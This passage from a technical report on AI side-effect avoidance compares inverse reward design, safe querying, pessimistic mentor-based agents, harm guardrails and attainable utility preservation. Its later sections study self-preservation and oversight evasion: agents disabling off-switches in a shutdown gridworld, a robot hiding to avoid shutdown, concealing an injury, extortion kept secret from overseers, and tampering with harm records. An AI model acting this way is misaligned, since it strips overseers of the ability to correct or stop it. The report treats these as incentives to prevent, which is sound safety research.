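The careful route is the best option in each of the last three columns. It has a lower expected cost than any faster route with more than a 2% chance of being forbidden, so even a slight suspicion that injuries are forbidden is enough for the agent to reject the hurtful route. No weight on an impact penalty could make the agent reject it.

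The result for the key route depends more on the numbers. If its chance of being forbidden were 0.01 instead of 0.05, it would score 0.9 and win. A 5% cap already allows it, and it wins with a reward of 1, but a 2% cap would exclude it until its chance of being forbidden fell to 2% or less. The worst-case and regret columns don't change when the probability falls to 0.01, unless the designer drops the hypothesis from $H$. If the robot thought that any movement might be forbidden, the worst-case rule would make it stand still.

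### Reading the written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated with the lava example, the robot gets its probabilities from the reward the designer wrote and the training environment she wrote it for.

The method describes a path $\xi$ by its features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward function by a list of weights $w$. The path then earns $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. The designer writes weights $\tilde w$, and an agent that optimises them in the training environment produces average features $\tilde\phi$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, as judged by the true weights. Bayes' rule then gives

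$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\kappa\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\, P(w),$$

where $\kappa$ measures how good she is at designing rewards, and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the weights she could have written.

In the lava example, the robot's path in training includes zero steps on lava, whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $Z(w)$, so it drops out. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. The robot can use the written reward to identify which of that reward's weights to distrust, but its estimates of how likely lava is to be bad, and how bad, come entirely from the prior.

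To plan, the robot draws a sample of weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from the posterior and applies the worst-case rule:

$$\max_\xi \min_i \; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi).$$

The agent can also take the minimum separately at every step, which is more cautious because different weights can be the worst at different steps. This version was much more reliable in tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because a minimum over the whole path requires a single sample to contain the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

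The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. Adding the same constant to all features doesn't change which path has the highest expected reward, but it can change which path has the best worst case. Suppose the encoding happens to give one of two actions features of zero. That action is worth 0 under every set of weights, so the robot picks it unless the other action is better under all of them. If the initial state is the zero point, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using the average features from training as the zero point worked best in the experiments, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. Designers of impact penalties face a similar choice of baseline.

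The experiments used a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. Robots that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while those using inverse reward design usually avoided it. This was true even when the robot had no feature for lava and saw each cell only as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. Both kinds of robot did much worse when the designer based her reward on the output of a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and the target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

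In another test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot couldn't tell which one the designer had meant to rely on, and it went to the target that both sensors detected.

A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't consider will also avoid good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect that robots will need to ask designers follow-up questions.

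### Locking unknown features and asking about them

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) relies on a robot asking its user what it may change. The robot has a list of features of its surroundings, such as the state of each door, carpet and box. It knows that it may change some of these (*free* features) and must not change others (*locked* features). The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

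If $x(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, it can find its best safe policy by solving a linear program:

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s,a) = 0 \text{ for all } s \in S_{\text{changed}}.$$

$S_{\text{changed}}$ contains every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value, and further constraints make the visits consistent with how the environment works. The rule amounts to a probability cap of zero, so the robot won't dirty a carpet without permission even if the carpet is 99% likely to be free. The constraint also covers every state along the way, so it rules out temporary changes as well as permanent ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest a softer category for things like doors, which the robot may open if it closes them before it finishes.

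In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Three slower routes require opening a door, and two of these also require moving a box. Other doors and boxes don't matter, because the robot wouldn't change them even if it were allowed to, so there's no point in asking about them. Suppose the user is willing to answer one query about at most $k$ features. If $u(Q, C)$ is the value of the robot's best safe policy after it asks about the features in $Q$, when the features in $C$ are the ones that are really free, the robot picks

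$$\min_Q \max_{Q',\,C} \big[u(Q', C) - u(Q, C)\big].$$

The robot uses the regret rule to choose its query, but it still acts under the zero cap. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in 6×6 rooms with ten carpets. Their algorithm found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only four.

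That setup assumes the robot already knows one safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. The robot must reach its goal, since it could otherwise satisfy every constraint by standing still. Each unknown feature has a known probability of being free. The robot asks about one feature at a time, trying to use as few questions as possible, until it either finds a safe route or proves that none exists.

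Suppose there are two routes to the switch. Both cross carpet 1. The upper route then crosses carpet 2, and the lower route crosses carpet 3. Carpet 1 is free with probability 0.5, and carpets 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6. A robot that starts by asking about the carpet most likely to be free on the most promising route asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with carpet 1, it asks only 1.7 on average, because it can stop if carpet 1 is locked, as neither route is then safe.

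In general, the robot chooses questions that help it reach one of two conclusions. It can conclude that no safe route exists once every route contains a carpet known to be locked. It can conclude that a safe route exists once every minimal set of carpets that could block all the routes contains one known to be free. In the example, these blocking sets are carpet 1 alone, and carpets 2 and 3 together. The simpler of the paper's two methods picks the question expected to make the most progress toward both conclusions. In rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both methods came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. With 14 carpets, finding each optimal question took about 41 seconds, far longer than either method needed.

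### Treating unprecedented events as possible disasters

A list of features limits the robot to prohibitions that somebody has given it the vocabulary to express. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, avoid this by having the agent consider a huge set of *world-models*, each of which predicts future observations and rewards from the agent's entire history. The agent ranks them by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fixed share, such as 95%. It then applies the worst-case rule to the models it has kept:

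$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_{95\%}} V_\nu(\pi).$$

This makes the agent avoid novelty. For any event that has never happened, there is a world-model that matches the true one except that rewards drop to their minimum forever once the event occurs. Both models have made the same predictions so far, so past data can't favour either one. If the agent keeps enough models, this one will be among them, and causing the event will look disastrous in the worst case.

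However, the share has to be high enough. In the room example, the hypothesis that nothing is forbidden has a probability of 0.75. At a share of 90%, the robot would keep this hypothesis and the ones about the vase and the injury, which together cover 95%. It would drop the one about the key and take the key route. At 99%, it would keep all four and take the careful route.

Cohen and Hutter prove that for any event in a chosen complexity class, designers can set the share so that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes that event for the first time. The designers don't have to know which events are bad or how to describe them.

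An agent like this won't explore, so it needs a *mentor*, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. When the agent estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better than the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own performance, it lets the mentor choose the action. Over time the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

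Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result without a worst-case rule. In their design, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. The agent maximises expected reward and gives control to a mentor whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever from now on, that value is at most

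$$(1-q) \cdot 1 + q \cdot (-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,q,$$

which reaches −1 when $q = 2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough. The name comes from the agent's position after a run of good rewards, when it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose.

The prior supplies $q$. It includes every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Some of these environments behave normally until the history passes a certain test and then pay $-L$ forever. The shorter the test, the more weight they get, and the data can't count against them before the test is passed. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for some constant $k_0$ that doesn't depend on the event, if

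$$L \ge 2^{K(E) + k_0},$$

the agent never triggers $E$ until a mentor has done so.

Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the required $L$, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs a factor of about $10^{30}$. The price of a larger $L$ is that the agent may call on its mentors more often. The bound on the expected number of steps at which it does this for safety is

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

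where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If mentors break vases often enough, vase-breaking stops being novel, and the agent may start to do it as well.

Cohen and Hutter's performance result holds only in the limit and for a single mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen show that their agent is noticeably worse than the best of several mentors in at most roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. Their safety bound also doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. But nobody could run the agent as defined, because its prior isn't computable, and even computable versions are very slow. The agent would also avoid beneficial events that no mentor could bring about, and it might build a successor that lacks its restraints.

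A simpler way to use a trusted person would be to train a model to imitate them and penalise the agent for departing from what the model predicts. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can fail in novel situations, where it matters most. There, a Bayesian imitator can't rule out that the person would do almost any simple thing, so it assigns some probability to many actions the person would never take. The agent can then pursue a bad reward for only a small penalty, and more training data barely helps. Uncertainty therefore weakens the penalty for dangerous actions, whereas in Cohen and Hutter's design it makes those actions look disastrous to the agent. Cohen and colleagues recommend an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

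### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a *guardrail* that rejects an agent's proposed action if the action's estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. But the true probability depends on which theory of the world is correct. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If that person is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. Following whoever predicts the most harm would be safe, but then even the least plausible member could veto anything.

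Their solution is to listen only to theories that are plausible enough. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. For an action in context $x$, it then uses the highest probability of harm among those it kept:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \text{kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau).$$

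Here $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ is its prior probability. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, the inequality holds at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability never rises in expectation as data arrive. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior is always at least $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$. In that case, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1. The maximum is then at least the true theory's estimate.

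If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.01 and the designers want 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. A theory with a probability just over 0.0005 could then block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the episode. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were common when $\alpha$ was close to 1, where the guardrail rejected very little. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all the theories. The bound makes the estimate safer in theory, but this experiment doesn't show that it leads to a better trade-off between reward and explosions.

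The experiment also shows that capping the risk of each action can still leave a high total risk. At a threshold of 10%, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds would be about 93%. Keeping the total risk below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2% per action.

The guardrail also needs data about harm, and records of harm can be wrong. As long as the recording works, a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm make the same predictions, and with a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail keeps both. If the theory of actual harm classifies tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

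### What the designer has to supply

Unlike AUP with random goals, the planning methods need a set of hypotheses that contains the truth, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if their robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of those values would match the true reward. In Zhang and colleagues' approach, a robot whose features cover only carpets, doors and boxes can never ask whether it is allowed to wake a baby. If Bengio and colleagues' set doesn't include the true theory, then even with independent data the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations, and these may be wrong about harm. Including every computable environment in the set largely solves this problem but makes the calculation infeasible.

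Most of the methods also need a prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which extends the lava method, assumes little about the space of possible rewards beyond a prior and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. In Bengio and colleagues' approach, designers have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the prior probability of the true theory, because they don't know which theory is true. If they overestimate that probability, they may set $\alpha$ too high and lose the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 method needs no probabilities, and their 2020 method uses them only to choose questions.

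Zhang and colleagues rely on a user's correct answers rather than a prior over prohibitions. The mentors in the two pessimistic designs have an easier job in one respect, because they have to avoid catastrophes in their own behaviour but don't have to recognise a catastrophic plan the agent is considering.

These requirements give the robot in the room different reasons to take the careful route. If its designer had pictured only empty rooms, inverse reward design would leave the probabilities for the vase, the person and the key at their prior values. A robot that avoids unprecedented events would take none of the faster routes until a mentor had done something similar, and a mentor who often picked up keys would eventually make the key route available. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the robot would take the careful route unless the user permitted one of the others. If it could ask about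 only one feature, the regret rule wouldn't help it choose, because permission for any of the three would raise its reward from 0.8 to 1. It would need the probabilities to see that the user is most likely to agree to the key.

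## Which forbidden outcomes leave every option intact?

A robot that suspects injuries are forbidden has a reason to take the careful route, but AUP doesn't provide one at any $\lambda$. Once the injured person has recovered, the robot can still do everything it could do before.

### Harms that pass

Turner and colleagues observe that AUP looks similar to the exact solution of their delayed-specification game if the proxy reward stands in for average reward before the correction. This substitution is reasonable for anything the designer had in mind when writing the proxy. But the proxy leaves out unknown prohibitions by definition, so using it here treats the expected harm from prohibited outcomes as zero.

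Compare two policies that differ at a single step. At step $h$, one of them hurts somebody, who recovers at once, and afterwards both pass through the same states. Suppose the true objective forbids the injury with probability $q$ and gives it a cost of $c$. If correction has a fixed chance $p$ of arriving at each step, the exact solution scores the harmful policy lower by

$$(1-p)^h\,\gamma^h\,q\,c.$$

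This is about 0.89 when $q = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, as in the room, and $h = 5$, $p = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.996$. Under AUP the difference is zero for every $q$ and $c$, because the proxy reward and the attainable value of every auxiliary goal are the same for both policies.

Recovery usually takes longer than that, and in the meantime an injured person may block a corridor or be unable to open a door for the robot. Some auxiliary goals then become temporarily harder to achieve, so AUP does penalize the injury. But if everything is back to normal after $k$ steps, the agent can wait and then carry on. As with changes that the agent can reverse, any goal with non-negative rewards then loses at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of its attainable value, which is less than 8% for twenty steps at $\gamma = 0.996$. The bound doesn't depend on how much the injury hurts, and it is the same for a door that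 jams for twenty steps. The jammed door would probably reduce attainable value more, since the robot needs doors for most of what it does.

The gridworld experiments don't test AUP on transient harm. AUP agents avoided the pacing person in the Damage environment, but a collision there makes the person disappear permanently. If the person had reappeared two steps later, the same bound would limit the loss to 0.8% of attainable value.

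Injuries are only one example. A robot might also read a private letter and reseal it, frighten a dog, or lie to a visitor about something that never comes up again. People could strongly object to all of these, but none of them necessarily makes a later goal harder to achieve.

The exact solution also gives such harms little weight when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so an agent may hurt someone to gain even slightly better options. But for any $\gamma$ below 1, the harm still counts in a choice between routes that leave the same options, such as the careful and hurtful ones.

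### Four routes under four rules

The room example can now include the exact solution that accounts for possible prohibitions. A violation still carries a penalty of 10, and the probabilities are still 0.1 for the vase, 0.1 for the injury and 0.05 for the key. For simplicity, the example assumes that what people forbid is independent of which end state they turn out to want. The score in the last column is the proxy reward minus the expected penalty for violations, plus average attainable value.

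| Option | AUP ($\lambda = 1$) | Option value | Reward minus expected cost | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Careful route | 0.8 | 1.47 | 0.8 | 1.47 |
| Vase route | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Hurtful route | 1.0 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Key route | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Best option | Hurtful | Key | Careful | Key |

The hurtful route ranks first under AUP and second on option value, but under the exact solution it is no better than standing still. The hurtful and careful routes leave the same options, so those options cancel out when the two are compared. Under the exact solution, as under the expected-cost rule, the hurtful route would therefore beat the careful one only if the chance that people forbid injuries were below 2%.

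In the exact solution, the key route scores only 0.03 better than the careful one. The careful route would score better if the chance that people forbid taking the key were 6% instead of 5%, or if the penalty for a violation were 11 instead of 10. The key route does better in the exact solution than under the expected-cost rule because it opens the locked room, though people might not want a robot to collect abilities in this way.

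The two hedges conflict over the key for a different reason than they conflict over the person. An agent that counts options and one that avoids possible prohibitions can compromise on the key by weighing the options it opens against the chance that it is forbidden. The hurtful route offers no such tradeoff, because its only drawback is that it may be prohibited.

### Is harm acceptable if people can recover from it?

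Turner discussed this problem with other researchers on an online forum while he was developing AUP. He had proposed that an impact measure should not depend on human values. Designers need such a measure most if they fail to teach an AI human values, and a measure that relied on the same teaching would probably fail too.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that a measure like this could rule out every catastrophe and still let AI do useful work. He wrote that if people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would have been a catastrophe. An impact measure would therefore seem to need some information about what people value in order to allow AlphaGo.

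Turner replied that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go and still leave them able to beat it later, for example by switching it off. A single defeat would ruin the goal of staying undefeated forever, but he didn't think people have goals of that form. He thought real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, and that an impact measure has worked if people can recover from whatever the agent does. Shah accepted that his example was a bit extreme and that it was probably fine to assume people don't have such goals.

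Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested that people might have the goal "never cause an instance of extreme suffering, including in computer simulations", which has the same form as never losing at Go. Turner was sceptical. If the goal is that extreme suffering should never happen, it is already unattainable, because extreme suffering has happened. He thought people instead want as little of it as possible. Under a "never" goal, learning about one terrible event in the distant past would mean the universe was partly ruined forever, which didn't sound right to him.

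Dai answered that people may want to avoid being responsible for extreme suffering, even though others have caused it before. A very capable AI could also cause far worse suffering than anything in history, so there is still a lot to lose.

Turner seems right that few people have an all-or-nothing "never" goal about the past. But this matters less than the exchange suggests, because the problem also arises from his own description of what people want. If less suffering is better, every instance of it makes things worse, even if everyone recovers. A sum of rewards treats suffering the same way, since a bad step lowers the total and the later steps continue as before. AUP leaves out the bad step because attainable value includes only future rewards.

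Turner also argued that AUP makes an agent care indirectly about approval. If people would switch the agent off for hurting someone, then hurting someone lowers the attainable value of its auxiliary goals. In the room, suppose that people switch the robot off with probability $s$ after the injury. Switching it off leaves the vase intact but prevents the robot from making the mosaic, so the mean absolute change is $s/3$. At $\lambda = 1$, the careful route scores higher only if $s$ is above 0.6.

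This penalty depends on how people react to the injury, so the robot could also avoid it by hiding what it had done. Dai raised a similar possibility, in which an AI extorts one group of people and forces them to keep the extortion secret from anyone who could turn the AI off. Turner thought an AUP agent would need to be extremely sure the extortion would stay secret to try this. He also pointed out that threats about what the agent will do later aren't credible if the measure evaluates each action as though the agent will do nothing afterwards.

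Turner conceded that AUP does nothing about suffering in simulations that an agent runs as part of its own reasoning. In the formal models, that reasoning has no effects of its own, which he considered a separate problem. He saw making temporary harms in general less likely as a bonus of an impact measure, not its main purpose. Dai asked why it wasn't the main purpose, since most people understand impact measures as a way to avoid side effects, which include temporary harms. Turner's narrower aim makes sense if the main danger is an AI that leaves people unable to correct it, but a designer who adopts it needs another way to keep the robot off the hurtful route.

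### Putting the injury on record

A defender of AUP can give a better reply than either of these, which is that the injury seems to carry no penalty only because the description of the state omits it. Suppose the state includes an entry that changes from "no" to "yes" when the robot hurts somebody and never changes back. "Nobody was ever hurt" is then an ordinary goal about the current state, and the robot can lose the ability to achieve it. The formal model allows this. The rewards that Turner and colleagues consider depend only on the current state, but a state can contain a record of the past.

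This goal has the form that Turner found implausible, where one event spoils everything after it. Its implausibility isn't a serious objection, because an auxiliary goal is used only for measurement and nobody has to hold it. The following test of the reply is original to this report.

We can add "nobody was ever hurt" to the room as a fourth auxiliary goal. Its attainable value is 0 after the hurtful route and 1 otherwise. The vase, hurtful and key routes now each change one goal out of four, so at $\lambda = 1$ they all score 0.75. With this addition, the careful route has the highest score, still 0.8, so AUP gives the answer most people would want.

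However, the result depends on how many other goals there are. Suppose the robot has 20 auxiliary goals, the number in the 2022 gridworld tests, and the injury affects only one of them. The mean absolute change is then 1/20, so the hurtful route scores 0.95 and wins again. With $n$ goals, the careful route wins only if $\lambda$ is greater than $n/5$. For 20 goals, $\lambda$ must be above 4, and an action that fully changed half of the goals would then be penalized by more than 2, while the robot earns at most 1 for crossing the room. Random goals have the same difficulty with narrow losses, such as the single shredded document.

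The designer can instead give the new goal a larger weight than the others. Under the exact solution, if the event is forbidden with probability $P(h)$ and costs $c$, the goal "$h$ never happened" should have weight $cP(h)$. Suppose the designer uses only goals of this kind, doing nothing never causes any of the events, and $\lambda = 1$. Each event that the policy causes then lowers one attainable value from 1 to 0, so the average penalty equals the expected cost of violations, and AUP becomes the expected-cost rule. In the room, the weights would be 1 for the vase, 1 for the person and 0.5 for the key, and every route would score the same as under that rule. The penalty now protects the person because the designer has listed possible prohibitions in it, with a probability and a cost for each.

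Recording everything would spare the designer from guessing which events matter, but every event would then permanently change the record the first time it happened, even the robot's first step onto a particular floor tile. Suppose the careful route takes ten steps and the hurtful route takes eight, and each step creates an entry. The careful route then makes ten permanent changes, while the hurtful route makes nine, including the injury. With one equally weighted goal for each entry staying blank, AUP penalises the careful route more and prefers the hurtful route at every $\lambda$, except where it prefers doing nothing to both.

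Random goals don't help either. In the earlier model, the end states are combinations of the vase's condition and whether the robot has entered the locked room. If we add the record of the injury, six end states are available after the careful route, because the robot could still hurt the person later, and three are available after the hurtful route. The expected attainable value of a random goal falls from 6/7 to 3/4, a loss of about 0.107, so the hurtful route scores 0.89 at $\lambda = 1$ and beats the careful route. The loss shrinks with each added record of an event that nobody minds and that the robot could still either cause or avoid. Ten such records raise the number of end states from 6 to 6,144 after the careful route and from 3 to 3,072 after the hurtful one, which reduces the loss to only about 0.00016.

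So the designer has to choose which events to record. The only reason to record injuries but not floor tiles is a belief that people might mind injuries. This belief needn't be precise or require knowing the full true objective. But it means that option preservation needs a list of what might be bad to cover transient harms, when it was supposed to work without one.

### The bucket of water

AUP can also make the opposite mistake and penalise a change that people don't mind. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, asks how an impact measure should treat a bucket of water. In Victoria Krakovna's retelling on AXRP, the bucket stands at the edge of a swimming pool, and an agent walking past may knock the water into the pool. People probably don't care if the water is ordinary, but they may care a lot if it is special in some way. The physical event is almost the same in both cases, and both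 are irreversible, since no one can pick the original water out of the pool.

Suppose an agent spills a bucket of water and can refill it from a pool. An auxiliary goal of having a full bucket of water stays attainable, but a goal of having the original water doesn't. Whether the agent incurs a penalty depends on which of these goals the designer included. Armstrong's example of irreplaceable water was the bath water of somebody's late husband. If people just need some liquid, even tinted alcohol might be an acceptable replacement.

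Turner thought this was the wrong way to look at the problem. He said AUP has little to do with literal reversibility. It is meant to keep the agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, and a spilled bucket doesn't threaten that power. This is a good answer if the concern is an AI taking over, but it doesn't help the widow, who has lost something irreplaceable even though her power over everything else is unchanged.

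Krakovna suggested two ways to tell when the agent should spill the water. One is to adjust the weight of the penalty relative to the task. If the agent is rushing to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, a low weight lets it knock the bucket over. But the same weight applies whether the water is special or not, so this method can only compare the fire's importance with an average bucket's. The other way is to give more weight to particular states or auxiliary goals, which distinguishes special water from ordinary water only if the weights contain information about what people value.

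She added that people might not have to provide this information directly, because an agent may be able to infer some of it from the state the world is already in. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others that does this by assuming people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it.

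Transient harms look harder to learn about this way. A room where someone was hurt last year and recovered may look the same as a room where nobody was ever hurt, so an agent can learn little from its present state about whether people mind being hurt. Objects such as a handrail or a first-aid kit may provide indirect evidence, if the agent can work out what they are for.

An agent that assigns probabilities to prohibitions has less trouble with the bucket. Suppose that knocking it over saves time worth 0.2 and that spilling special water means a loss of 10. If the agent gives the water a 1% chance of being special, the expected loss is 0.1 and it should take the shortcut. If it learns that a widow keeps the bucket there and won't let anyone touch it, the probability might rise to 50% and the expected loss to 5. The agent can then walk around the pool without becoming more cautious about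 other buckets. It still needs a reasonable starting probability, and under a worst-case rule it would avoid every bucket it couldn't rule out as special.

Chaotic environments raise the same problem on a larger scale. Daniel Filan suggested on AXRP that a butterfly's accidental effect on the weather probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but that deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city should. He asked what distinguishes the two, other than that people care about only one of them.

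One solution would be to ignore effects that are too chaotic for people to predict, which is roughly how people judge responsibility. In a forum discussion, Krakovna warned that this could backfire with a very capable AI. It might be able to predict such effects and produce them on purpose, and it would have a reason to if they were exempt from the penalty.

Some changes are welcome. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the AI system running their chemical plant finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work. People would want it to do so, but an impact regularizer would give it an incentive not to. They admit that such lucky discoveries may be rare, but they think designers shouldn't neglect the possibility.

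Lindner and colleagues conclude that measuring the size of a change isn't enough, because the true objective also depends on whether the change is good, bad or neutral. AUP lets designers express this by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what they value. But these goals have to approximate people's preferences about the environment in every state the agent might reach, and designers can get them wrong in the same way they got the proxy wrong.

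### Can a measure be value-independent, safe and useful?

In 2019, Shah argued more generally that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. He wrote that researchers were clearly aiming for independence and safety but usually said little about usefulness.

It's easy to get independence and safety if usefulness doesn't matter. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of at most 1 and gets a penalty of 2 for anything other than doing nothing. The agent will always do nothing, so it is safe as long as inaction is safe. The penalty also takes no account of what people value. Shah used this example to show that Turner's list of desirable properties was missing one, since a penalty that made the agent useless had nearly all of them.

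The bucket example shows why all three are hard to combine. Suppose two houses are physically identical, down to the bucket by the pool. In one, the owner wants the agent to take the shortest path and would be glad to have the bucket emptied. In the other, the water is irreplaceable, and losing it would be the worst possible outcome for the owner. A value-independent measure must give the spill the same penalty in both houses. If that penalty is low, the agent causes a disaster in the second house, and if it is high, the agent fails to do something useful in the first.

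This is close to a proof if human values could be anything at all, but Turner argues that they are more limited. He expected real catastrophes to destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals, which a measure could detect without knowing anyone's values. He challenged critics to describe a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and said he had yet to see one. Extinction supports his view, because hardly any human goal survives it. Transient harm counts against it, because almost everyone thinks terrible suffering is bad even when the person can pursue all the same goals afterwards. One injury in a room isn't a catastrophe, but an AI system that controls many robots could cause a great many injuries, and AUP wouldn't penalize any of them.

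Turner also warned against concluding too quickly that something is impossible, because it is often hard to tell whether a thing can't be done or nobody has yet seen how to do it. He had been working on AUP for only two months. Shah acknowledged that he hadn't proved his claim, or even argued for it strongly enough that everyone should mostly believe it. He wanted anyone who proposed a new measure to explain why the claim didn't apply to it.

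When Turner said that AUP agents would pay attention to approval, Shah replied that this made AUP less independent of values. If AUP relied mainly on approval, he would consider it a way of learning values and not an impact measure. Using a record of injuries to protect people also sacrifices some of the independence that Turner had wanted. Turner later withdrew his endorsement of grading impact measures against the list.

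Krakovna came to agree with Shah, saying on AXRP in 2021 that it's probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and independent of values, but she didn't think this mattered much. Designers can include information about human preferences in how the agent represents the world, or in the weights on the options it should preserve. She had written in the forum discussion of the bucket that this was fine as long as an impact measure needed less information than learning people's values in general. Armstrong agreed, and thought it would need less because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

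People who disagree about almost everything else seem to agree that a robot should avoid hurting them, so a designer could add injuries to the penalty without settling what the true objective is. It is much less clear that they agree about private letters or white lies.

Krakovna was not sure that including preferences in an impact measure would be easier than learning values without one. She thought a separate term for low impact might help by making the reward function easier for people to interpret. Someone who inspected the robot before it crossed the room could then notice, for example, that its penalty had a term for the vase but none for the person.

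## Whose options count, and should an agent be penalised for gaining them?

In the room, AUP penalises the robot for taking the key, even though an agent unsure of its objective should want the key. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that penalising gains seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at pursuing the correct objective.

### Why AUP charges for gains

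Their reason is that people also have to be able to give the agent the correct objective. Suppose a factory robot predicts that its designers will shut it down if it does nothing. It earns no reward while it is off, so it has an incentive to hide. A penalty on losses alone does not apply to hiding, because the robot can achieve more in hiding than after a shutdown. AUP penalises this increase. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it, and AUP also penalises a robot that switches itself off when nobody was going to, since that is a loss.

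The Correction gridworld tests this. The agent has to reach a goal cell, but the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch by touching it. Two steps are too few to reach the goal, so the best the agent can do is leave the switch alone and fail its task.

Only two of the seven agents let the shutdown happen. Both were AUP agents that planned ahead and were penalised for any change in attainable value, one with the stepwise baseline and the other with the inaction baseline. The AUP agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, as did the relative reachability agent, because staying on doesn't lower any attainable value. The losses-only agent had reached the best outcome in the other four gridworlds, so the experimental evidence for penalising gains comes only from the Correction gridworld.

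The AUP agent without a model also disabled the switch, even though its penalty covered gains. The penalty compares only a single step, and a shutdown that the agent could still prevent one step later barely affects that comparison. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, the penalty at their default settings is about 0.003, while reaching the goal is worth 1. The agent left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. At such weights it never completes its task, so it probably had no reason to avoid shutdown.

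AUP with the starting-state baseline failed in the same way. Turner and colleagues blame delayed effects here too, but a simpler explanation is that the agent is on at the start, so staying on hardly counts as a change. Penalising gains deters the agent from disabling the off-switch only if the baseline includes the shutdown and the agent looks far enough ahead to foresee it. The planning agents simulated nine steps. If the shutdown had been due later than that, they might have disabled the switch too, because the simulation would have ended with the agent still able to pursue its auxiliary goals.

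In a 2022 test, Turner and colleagues found that dropping the absolute value changed nothing. They ran the test only in Options and Damage, which have no off-switch, so the result doesn't add much here. The table shows how each rule should treat three actions, assuming the agent foresees any shutdown.

| Rule | Disabling an off-switch | Switching itself off when nobody else would | Taking the key |
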